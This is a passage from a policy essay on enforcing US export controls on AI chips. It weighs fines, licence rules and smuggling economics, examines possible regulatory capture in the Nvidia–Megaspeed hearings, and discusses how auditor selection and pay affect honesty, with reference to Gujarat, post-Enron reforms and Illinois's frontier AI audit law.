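Peters told Congress that present fines are too low to deter, but did not propose a figure. The maximum is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise the multiple to four, though courts and officials could still impose less. Applied Materials paid the maximum, which implies transactions worth about $126 million. Under the bill, it could have faced a fine of about $504 million.

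In the Keelung case, the smuggling profit was between 53% and 91% of a server's value on the prosecutors' figures, depending on whose estimate of the value is right. If the profit is a share m of the value, the fine is k times the value, and the smuggler expects to pay the fine with probability p, smuggling stops being worthwhile when p × k exceeds m.

- With a fine of twice the value, p must be above 27% to 45%.
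- With a fine of four times the value, p must be above 13% to 23%.

The higher fine would halve the chance of punishment needed to deter a smuggler, but only if the smuggler could pay it, and a front company usually can't.

Some of the fines may fall on companies that meant to comply. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), government-led training and outreach on export controls have slowed while penalties have risen. Companies that don't understand a rule will break it by accident, and enforcement officers who spend time on these cases have less time for smugglers.

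### Licences for five more countries

The BIS rule released in November 2026, which also covers remote access, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries unacceptable, and that the Commerce Secretary may add others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

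A licence requirement makes the government review an order before the chips leave. In the Super Micro case, the alleged front company was in Southeast Asia, and only the seller's own staff had to approve its orders. If it was in one of the listed countries, the same orders would now need government approval as well. Officials would still be reading the buyer's own papers, but they could compare applications to different sellers and ask the buyer's government about the site.

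Smugglers can respond to stricter enforcement by changing routes. In the Keelung case, most of the servers that reached China allegedly went through Indonesia, but some went through Japan and Hong Kong. Tighter control of shipments through Indonesia would make the Japanese route more attractive, much as the road audits may have pushed officials from stealing materials to hiring relatives. BIS would therefore learn little from a fall in suspicious shipments to the five countries unless it also checked for sudden growth in orders from their neighbours.

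The new licences will also add to the bureau's workload. Mondaq notes that the budget request does not mention the existing backlog. Long queues give officials another opportunity to take bribes, since an honest buyer in a hurry may pay to have its application read first.

### How many chips get through, and at what price

Nobody can directly count the chips that smugglers move, so it is hard to judge whether enforcement is working. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is so wide that the true figure could fall by half the following year and still be within it. Prosecutions are also inconclusive, because a rise in cases may mean more smuggling or better detective work.

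Prices are easier to observe, but there is no consistent public record of them. Reuters reported in 2023 that sellers in Shenzhen were asking about $20,000 for an Nvidia A100 chip, roughly double the usual price. In 2025 the Financial Times found servers with newer B200 chips selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. The reports cover different products at different times, so they don't show that the premium fell.

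Even with reliable price data, a rising premium on smuggled chips would be ambiguous. The premium rises when enforcement makes smuggling riskier, because fewer people will do it and they want more for the risk. It also rises when Chinese companies want more chips, perhaps for a new model, even if enforcement hasn't changed. If the premium rises while the number of chips sold falls, supply has probably tightened, but if both rise, demand has probably grown.

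Whatever the cause, a higher premium gives each smuggler more money for bribes. If smugglers sell 10,000 chips at $15,000 above the legal price, and enforcement then halves their sales while the premium rises to $40,000, their total income from the premium grows from $150 million to $200 million.

| | Chips smuggled | Premium per chip | Total premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | $15,000 | $150 million |
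| After | 5,000 | $40,000 | $200 million |

In this example, stricter enforcement halves the number of chips that get through, but the remaining smugglers have $50 million more to spend on transport, false papers and bribes. This total grows whenever the premium per chip rises by a larger factor than sales fall. An agency that succeeds in tightening supply should therefore expect smugglers to offer its officers larger bribes, and should strengthen its checks on those officers at the same time.

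### From villages to rich and state-backed violators

The effect sizes in these studies probably don't carry over to chips. In Olken's villages, the missing money came to about $2,400 on a typical grant, and the main threat was public shame and a lost election. The owner of a front company doesn't face voters and could make millions. Olken found that theft fell most where officials had most to lose, which suggests that punishment matters, and the Brazilian results are consistent with this. But a smuggler can escape punishment more easily than a mayor can, by leaving the country or registering a new company.

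An average effect is also less informative when a few violators cause most of the harm. Suppose 100 small smugglers move 100 chips each and one large smuggler moves 40,000. If tougher enforcement stops 30 of the small smugglers, the number of violators falls by about 30%, as theft did in Indonesia, but the number of smuggled chips falls by only 6%. The large smuggler can also best afford thousands of replicas or a bribe for an inspector.

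Wealth can also deter violations, because an established company has a share price to protect and will need export licences in the future. It may still look for a lawful or unregulated substitute. For example, a company that can no longer import chips may rent them abroad, and if the rules on renting tighten, it may split its account among several providers.

Olken's worry about repeat dealings is more serious for chip inspections. A country may have a handful of large data centres and one or two officers who inspect them, so the same people will meet repeatedly. The Brazilian method of sending a large, well-paid team would make bribery harder, but 65 officers spread around the world could seldom form such a team.

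State-backed violators are furthest from what the experiments tested, because Indonesia, Brazil and the state of Gujarat were inspecting people under their own authority. A government that wants chips for its military can reimburse a smuggler's fine, refuse to extradite the smuggler and treat lost shipments as a programme expense. The November rule provides for American officials to put pressure on the countries that chips pass through. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by adding entities to its trade blacklist. None of the field studies measures how governments respond to such threats.

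BIS could produce better evidence itself. If Congress funds the new officers, they will not all arrive at once, so the bureau could choose by lottery which of several similar posts gets an officer first. It could then check servers at randomly chosen sites in each area and compare the share that is missing or fake. Large smuggling operations may be too rare for this comparison to detect a change in them, but BIS would at least learn whether inspectors on an extra visit find anything that was not evident from the seller's paperwork.

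## Capture: when the overseer serves the overseen

Better evidence about smuggling helps only if an agency's leaders want to catch smugglers. Evasion and bribery defeat inspections one at a time, but capture can weaken all of them at once, even if every inspector is honest, because the captured official may be the one who writes the rules, sets the budget or decides which cases to pursue.

### How an industry wins over its overseer

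In his classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or help fix prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. The public puts up little resistance because each person loses little. If a rule takes $1 from each of 100 million people and gives $10 million to each of ten firms, the firms will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will notice. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads, as did states whose railways had less to fear from road competition.

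This account fits companies that want rules, such as a large AI developer that backs an audit law its smaller rivals can hardly afford to comply with. Chip exporters, however, mostly want fewer rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls capture "corrosive" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against competitors.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a government made up of Congress and an agency. Congress sets the terms for a firm without knowing its true costs, which the agency sometimes learns. If the costs are low and the agency hides this from Congress, the firm earns extra profit. The firm can reward the agency's officials by giving them jobs later, befriending them, not criticizing them in public, or contributing to the politicians who control the agency. Most of these exchanges are too informal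 to count as bribes.

Such favours are less efficient than cash. If each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the firm can offer benefits worth at most V ÷ (1 + λ). Congress must then reward the agency by at least that much for reporting its evidence. If V is $30 million and λ is 0.5, the reward must be at least $20 million. Congress can also reduce V, the amount that depends on the agency's report, by letting the firm keep less of what it saves, but the firm then has less reason to cut its costs. The agency in the model can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the groups with the most power over it are those that gain from its silence.

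Later writers described capture that needs no exchange. Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can give an agency so much technical detail that only the industry can follow the discussion. James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators pick up the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official who asks Nvidia how a chip works may also adopt Nvidia's opinion of the export rules.

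The evidence on staff who move between agencies and industry is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that government lawyers who left to defend companies had generally been tougher before they left, perhaps because a tough record shows employers a lawyer's skill.

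### What counts as proof

People often call a regulator captured when they simply dislike its decision. Carpenter and the historian David Moss objected to this habit in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and asked anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- **A public interest defeated.** The accuser states what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and shows that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
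- **A mechanism.** The industry did something that could plausibly have caused the move.
- **Intent.** The industry meant to bring it about.

They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation. Most complaints about chip controls allege weak capture, which is a reason to repair the controls rather than abolish them.

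The standard for capture has to be applied carefully when a seller polices its own customers. The public interest is easier to establish than usual, because the law already bars the chips from certain destinations. The mechanism is also obvious, because the seller's revenue comes from the customer. Intent is harder to establish. The standard would be met if a customer cultivated the seller's managers to escape scrutiny, but not if the seller merely skimped on compliance to save money, because its interests would have matched the customer's without anyone winning it over. In that case, the government created the problem by relying on the seller.

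Two relationships therefore need examining: the customer's influence on the seller, and the seller's influence on the government that should be checking it.

### Megaspeed and the block list

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. GZERO Media reports that in 2023 it joined Nvidia's partner programme for cloud companies, which gave it priority access to new products, and that it named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as an "anchor partner". The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026) cites a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month.

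Also in June 2025, a Commerce official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, and the police took her passport. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, relaying the New York Times, says shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Most was listed as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. At the server prices assumed for the Super Micro case, $800 million buys roughly 13,000 to 21,000 chips. A Blackwell chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, so even 13,000 of them could almost complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

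These shipments show that Nvidia's own precaution failed, but they don't prove smuggling, because Malaysia was a lawful destination. The block list had no legal force. Commerce didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, when it also added related companies in Malaysia and Thailand.

One explanation comes from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, who oversees compliance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia may not have disclosed the block to the manufacturers that build and distribute its servers in Southeast Asia. If those manufacturers didn't know about the block, it could stop only Nvidia's direct sales. The summary also says Teter ordered the block in October 2025, not June. The two dates may refer to different steps, but neither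 explains why shipments continued until February.

According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's staff to examine their systems during a visit, and that this led to the ban. Nvidia had noticed a real warning sign, but as in the Super Micro case, suspicion inside the company did not stop the servers.

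Nvidia had a compliance team of only about three dozen, which left few people for follow-up. Since 2022 it has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team, according to The Business Times. The same lawyer, Teter, was responsible for both compliance and lobbying. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes Teter as the leader of the campaign to sell more chips to China. A lawyer can do both jobs honestly, but they conflict because compliance can stop sales that the lobbying was meant to win.

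### What the hearings found

Congress questioned Huang and Teter in the first three days of December 2026. Much of what is public comes from politicians' summaries, but the House committees released the transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December (CBS News, *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*).

In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. He now told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he blamed companies several steps down the supply chain and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that in his House interview he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. He said he had relied on Teter. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia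 lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Teter had then denied being the person in charge.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). That would fit capture, since a captured overseer may avoid finding out. But Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* that Nvidia could have done its best to track its chips and still missed a sophisticated customer. Teter's evidence points to a tolerance for missing chips rather than a failure to notice them. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips couldn't be located.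 Fifty chips fill about six servers, so a smuggler who knew of such a tolerance could take six servers from every site.

Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials have linked her to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and in November the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. The affair bears on capture because it gave a customer's executive a personal tie to the head of the company vetting that customer. In late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, to ask about the Megaspeed investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Asked whether Huang had wanted the call made as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called.

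Kessler referred him to the enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an open investigation. By that account, the investigators did not give in, which is evidence against the idea that Nvidia had captured them.

The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed raises more doubt. International Business Times UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several other agencies had favoured blacklisting the company for months, and pointed to Commerce's control of the process. President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off to avoid angering China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* notes that press reports during the hearing suggested Lutnick might have obstructed smuggling investigations. Lutnick says he has nothing to hide and has agreed to testify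 on 17 December.

| | Megaspeed's influence on Nvidia | Nvidia's influence on Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest defeated | Possibly: shipments followed the block, but diversion is unproven | Possibly: the blacklisting was slow, but diplomacy may explain it |
| Mechanism | Large orders; a personal relationship | Lobbying; frequent contact with officials |
| Intent | Not shown | Nvidia wanted sales, but nothing public shows that it sought this delay |

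Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says Alice Huang left in 2025 and that it is conducting an internal investigation. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues. Nvidia says it complies with export law and is cooperating, and Teter said in November that the "voluntary block remains in place". The company has not explained the shipments.

Nvidia has also promised changes, including location-tracking software and a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. Its board now has a committee on national security and export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The reporting line to the board matters most, because an officer who answered only to the chief executive could do little about a customer the chief executive favoured.

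### A government that restricts chips and profits from them

The US government has a conflict of interest of its own. In August 2025 it announced a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the sales, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). In December 2025 it approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, and raised its share to 25%. US law forbids taxes on exports, so the government planned to route the Taiwanese-made chips through the United States and collect the money as an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*.

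If an H200 sells for $30,000, the government's share is $7,500. The share on about 31,000 chips would equal BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026. The administration licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. If buyers took them all on the same terms, the government would collect about $6.75 billion. The true figure may be much lower, because a licence doesn't guarantee a sale and China has considered limiting purchases.

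None of this money would go to the official who decides on a licence. Any pressure to approve one would come from leaders who want the revenue or the trade deal. The share also gives those leaders a reason to oppose smuggling, since a smuggled Blackwell chip earns the government nothing and may replace an H200 sale that would have brought in money. A government that cared only about revenue would grant licences readily while cracking down on smuggling.

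The way officials prepared the H200 conditions has drawn more criticism. According to the House committee's summary, Kessler sent Teter the draft national security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, then combined their edits and presented their position on a call with US agencies. The committee's headline claim that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions goes further than its evidence. Reuters could not establish whether Commerce had adopted any of the edits. Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie* reports the department's reply that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the result was thorough and strict.

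Some consultation is sensible, because officials who have never run a data centre may write conditions that nobody can meet. But here the buyers the conditions were meant to restrain commented on them through a seller that wanted the sale. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as linked to China's military. Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked to buy H200s through two firms that press reports describe as fronts. He questioned whether diversion within China mattered, and a seller that doubts the purpose of a condition is unlikely to enforce it vigorously.

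### Capture or policy?

Those who see capture can use the administration's own words to define the public interest. In January 2026, Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, read a House committee a statement, copied word for word from the administration, that denying adversaries advanced AI compute is a matter of national security. Licensing hundreds of thousands of chips for China looks like a move away from that aim and towards Nvidia's.

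Critics can cite lobbying and money as the mechanism of capture. Huang told Congress that the White House had solicited a donation for its new ballroom, reportedly $25 million, and that he considered it an "honor" to give. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks said that Nvidia donated shortly before the administration allowed the H200 sales. In an opening statement reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged payments of a million dollars for the president's inauguration and another million for a dinner with him, and said that Trump and Lutnick's family appear to own Nvidia shares. Nvidia has argued for these sales in public, so its intent is hardly in dispute.

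The other view is that an elected president made a choice he was entitled to make. He made it openly, and Congress could have overruled him. Supporters argue that exports keep foreign companies dependent on American technology and pay for American research. Huang has argued that the restrictions did not slow China's progress. The H200 is also not Nvidia's best chip, and Blackwell chips remained off limits. Fox News' *Nvidia CEO* reported that lawmakers disagree about whether the sales are a dangerous concession or good strategy, so it is hard to say that the decision defeated an agreed public interest.

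Capture can happen in the open, as it did when the industries Stigler studied got what they wanted through public laws. The case for capture here lacks proof of causation, because a president who already wanted a trade deal with China might have approved the H200 without any lobbying or donations. The public evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest, but it does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

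The drafts of the H200 conditions could change that. If Commerce dropped conditions that security officials wanted and the Chinese buyers disliked, and recorded no other reason, critics would have a specific decision to point to. If Commerce kept those conditions despite the buyers' edits, the consultation would look much more like ordinary licensing.

### Why higher stakes reach the rule-maker

Whoever writes a rule can legalize, at every site, conduct that an inspector could only hide. In *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (2011), Bård Harstad and Jakob Svensson modelled firms that can comply with a rule, bribe an official to get around it or lobby the government to relax it. In their model, firms tend to bribe while small, then switch to lobbying once they have invested enough to make it worth the cost. Nauro Campos and Francesco Giovannoni's *Lobbying, Corruption and Political Influence*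 (2007) used data on about 4,000 firms in 25 post-communist countries and found that lobbying and corruption were, if anything, substitutes, and that lobbying seemed much more effective.

The bribe model shows how enforcement can encourage the switch. Suppose inspectors catch a firm five times a year, but it gains enough to carry on regardless. If F is $100 million and q is 0.1, each case costs the firm $57.75 million in bribes and expected penalties. Suppose also that a $10 million lobbying campaign could remove the rule for a year.

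| Inspectors | Cost per case | Cost per year | Extra chance of success that justifies lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take bribes | $57.75 million | $289 million | 3.5 percentage points |
| Honest | $100 million | $500 million | 2 percentage points |
| Honest, F doubled | $200 million | $1 billion | 1 percentage point |

Better inspectors and higher fines make a lobbying campaign worth funding at lower odds of success. A small smuggler facing $1 million a year in penalties would not spend $10 million on lobbyists, but a chipmaker with billions of dollars in sales at stake could justify spending that much even if success were unlikely.

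Heavier penalties for bribery don't stop this, because lobbying is legal and a donor need not ask for anything specific. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an official who takes a campaign contribution commits extortion only if he or she explicitly promises something in return. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting is not, by itself, an "official act" that a bribe can buy. A company that pays for goodwill and access therefore runs little risk of the penalty T, and raising T only makes lobbying more attractive compared with bribery.

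Other measures can limit some of this influence. Commerce could publish its draft licence conditions, the names of everyone who commented and the reason for each change. Officials who decide on licences, and the ministers above them, could be required to sell their shares in chipmakers. BIS could hire enough engineers to judge what is practical without asking Nvidia. Congress could go further and write the limits on chip exports into law, following Laffont and Tirole's advice to leave less to one official's decision. The limits would then be harder to weaken through private lobbying, but slower to update when a new chip makes them obsolete.

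## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A government can write strict rules, free of industry influence, and still let the inspected company choose who checks it. This is the normal arrangement for third-party audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire its auditor directly. Illinois has chosen the same arrangement for its new audits of AI developers.

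### How a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one AI developer and can expect five more years of work if the developer is satisfied. If a critical report would halve its chance of keeping the client, writing one costs the auditor an average of $750,000 (0.5 × 5 × $300,000). If only one lenient report in 20 is discovered, leniency is still more profitable unless discovery would cost the auditor more than $15 million. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody offers it a bribe.

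A developer that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. If one auditor in ten is lenient, an official who draws names at random will pick a lenient auditor 10% of the time, while a developer that knows the auditors' reputations can pick one every time.

A firm that could not choose its auditor could still bribe one. In the earlier data-centre example, a firm would pay up to $85 million to hide a violation, far more than any audit fee. But it would have to make an explicit offer, which the auditor could refuse or report.

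Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. If that were entirely right, changing who hires and pays them would achieve little.

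### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has used private environmental auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire one each year. The auditor visited for about a day three times a year and measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The report went to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Every four-person audit team needed relevant science degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

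Prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories paid an average of about $500 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Some reports sold for as little as $200. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

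The researchers and the regulator tested a replacement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
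- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. This was a back-check, a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases, made to test the first inspector's reports.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

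Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

The old system produced many false reports. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where they would be least likely to attract attention.

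| | Factory hired its auditor | Auditor assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: engineers' readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: gap between auditors' and engineers' compliance rates | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditors may not have been to blame for all of the original gap, because factories knew when they were coming and could run their filters that day, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests. But that would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

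Audit firms that worked under both systems provide stronger evidence. By the second year, 15 of the 34 firms had clients in both groups. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories that had not hired it than at factories that had. The firms had the skill to report accurately all along, and they could control their bias.

### Why honest reports reduced pollution

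Factories with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other group. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings under the old system, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

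The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities more than 70% of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. An accurate audit of an AI developer would change little if no official were willing to act on it.

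Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge it, since back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors. The reform did not make more factories file reports. Roughly 30% of factories in each group filed none, possibly including some of the dirtiest.

### Which part did the work?

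Each factory got the whole package or none of it, because the sample was too small to test every part separately. The experiment therefore does not show which part a legislature could safely leave out.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at assigned factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year. This suggests that accuracy pay made reports more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at such factories afterwards.

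The higher fee by itself probably didn't change auditors' behavior much. Taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about $520 more per factory, but the new fee was only about $420 above the old average. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, however often engineers repeated the readings. And if the fee did not cover laboratory tests, an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip them.

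In January 2015, Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* likewise describes the changes as part of what the researchers had tested.

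### What changed after Enron

*Making environmental audits honest*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares the problem to the Enron scandal. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than its managers, now appoints the audit firm and sets the fee. The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must be replaced after five years. A new oversight board registers audit firms, re-examines some of their work and can fine or bar them. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory levy into a central pool that funds the board.

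US lawmakers did not require companies to change audit firms, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the country's financial regulator, the SEC, had supported such a rule. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.

The oversight board's inspections seem to have improved audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to allow inspections. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. Access was not random, however, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result.

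A firm could undermine these inspections by learning in advance which audits the board would re-examine. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of those audits. KPMG employees then revised some of the files. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over this and over cheating in internal exams. Gujarat's back-checks would also have lost much of their value if auditors had known which readings the engineers would repeat.

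### Illinois: a compulsory audit by a chosen auditor

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier laws of California and New York have no such requirement. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

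Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the Act, says the audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit of the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. An auditor who followed the narrower reading might never check whether the developer's incident reports were complete.

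The Act rules out some obvious conflicts of interest. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer may have no financial interest in the auditor. These clauses stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but they don't stop it from replacing the auditor the next year after an unfavourable one.

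Gujarat's failed system was in some ways stricter than Illinois's, because it certified auditors and made them leave a client after three years. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and to follow accepted auditing standards, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions no state licence for auditors and no limit on how long they may keep a client. The industry has hardly begun to agree on standards for AI safety audits, so the developer will have a lot of say in who counts as competent.

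Illinois does better on auditor access and public disclosure. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Employees also get an anonymous way to report problems inside the company and a state hotline to call. A worker who knows that a safety test never took place could expose an audit report that lists it as completed.

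According to Carahsoft, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. These amounts are small for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, which may care more about the contents of the published report than about the fine.

### California: a register of auditors

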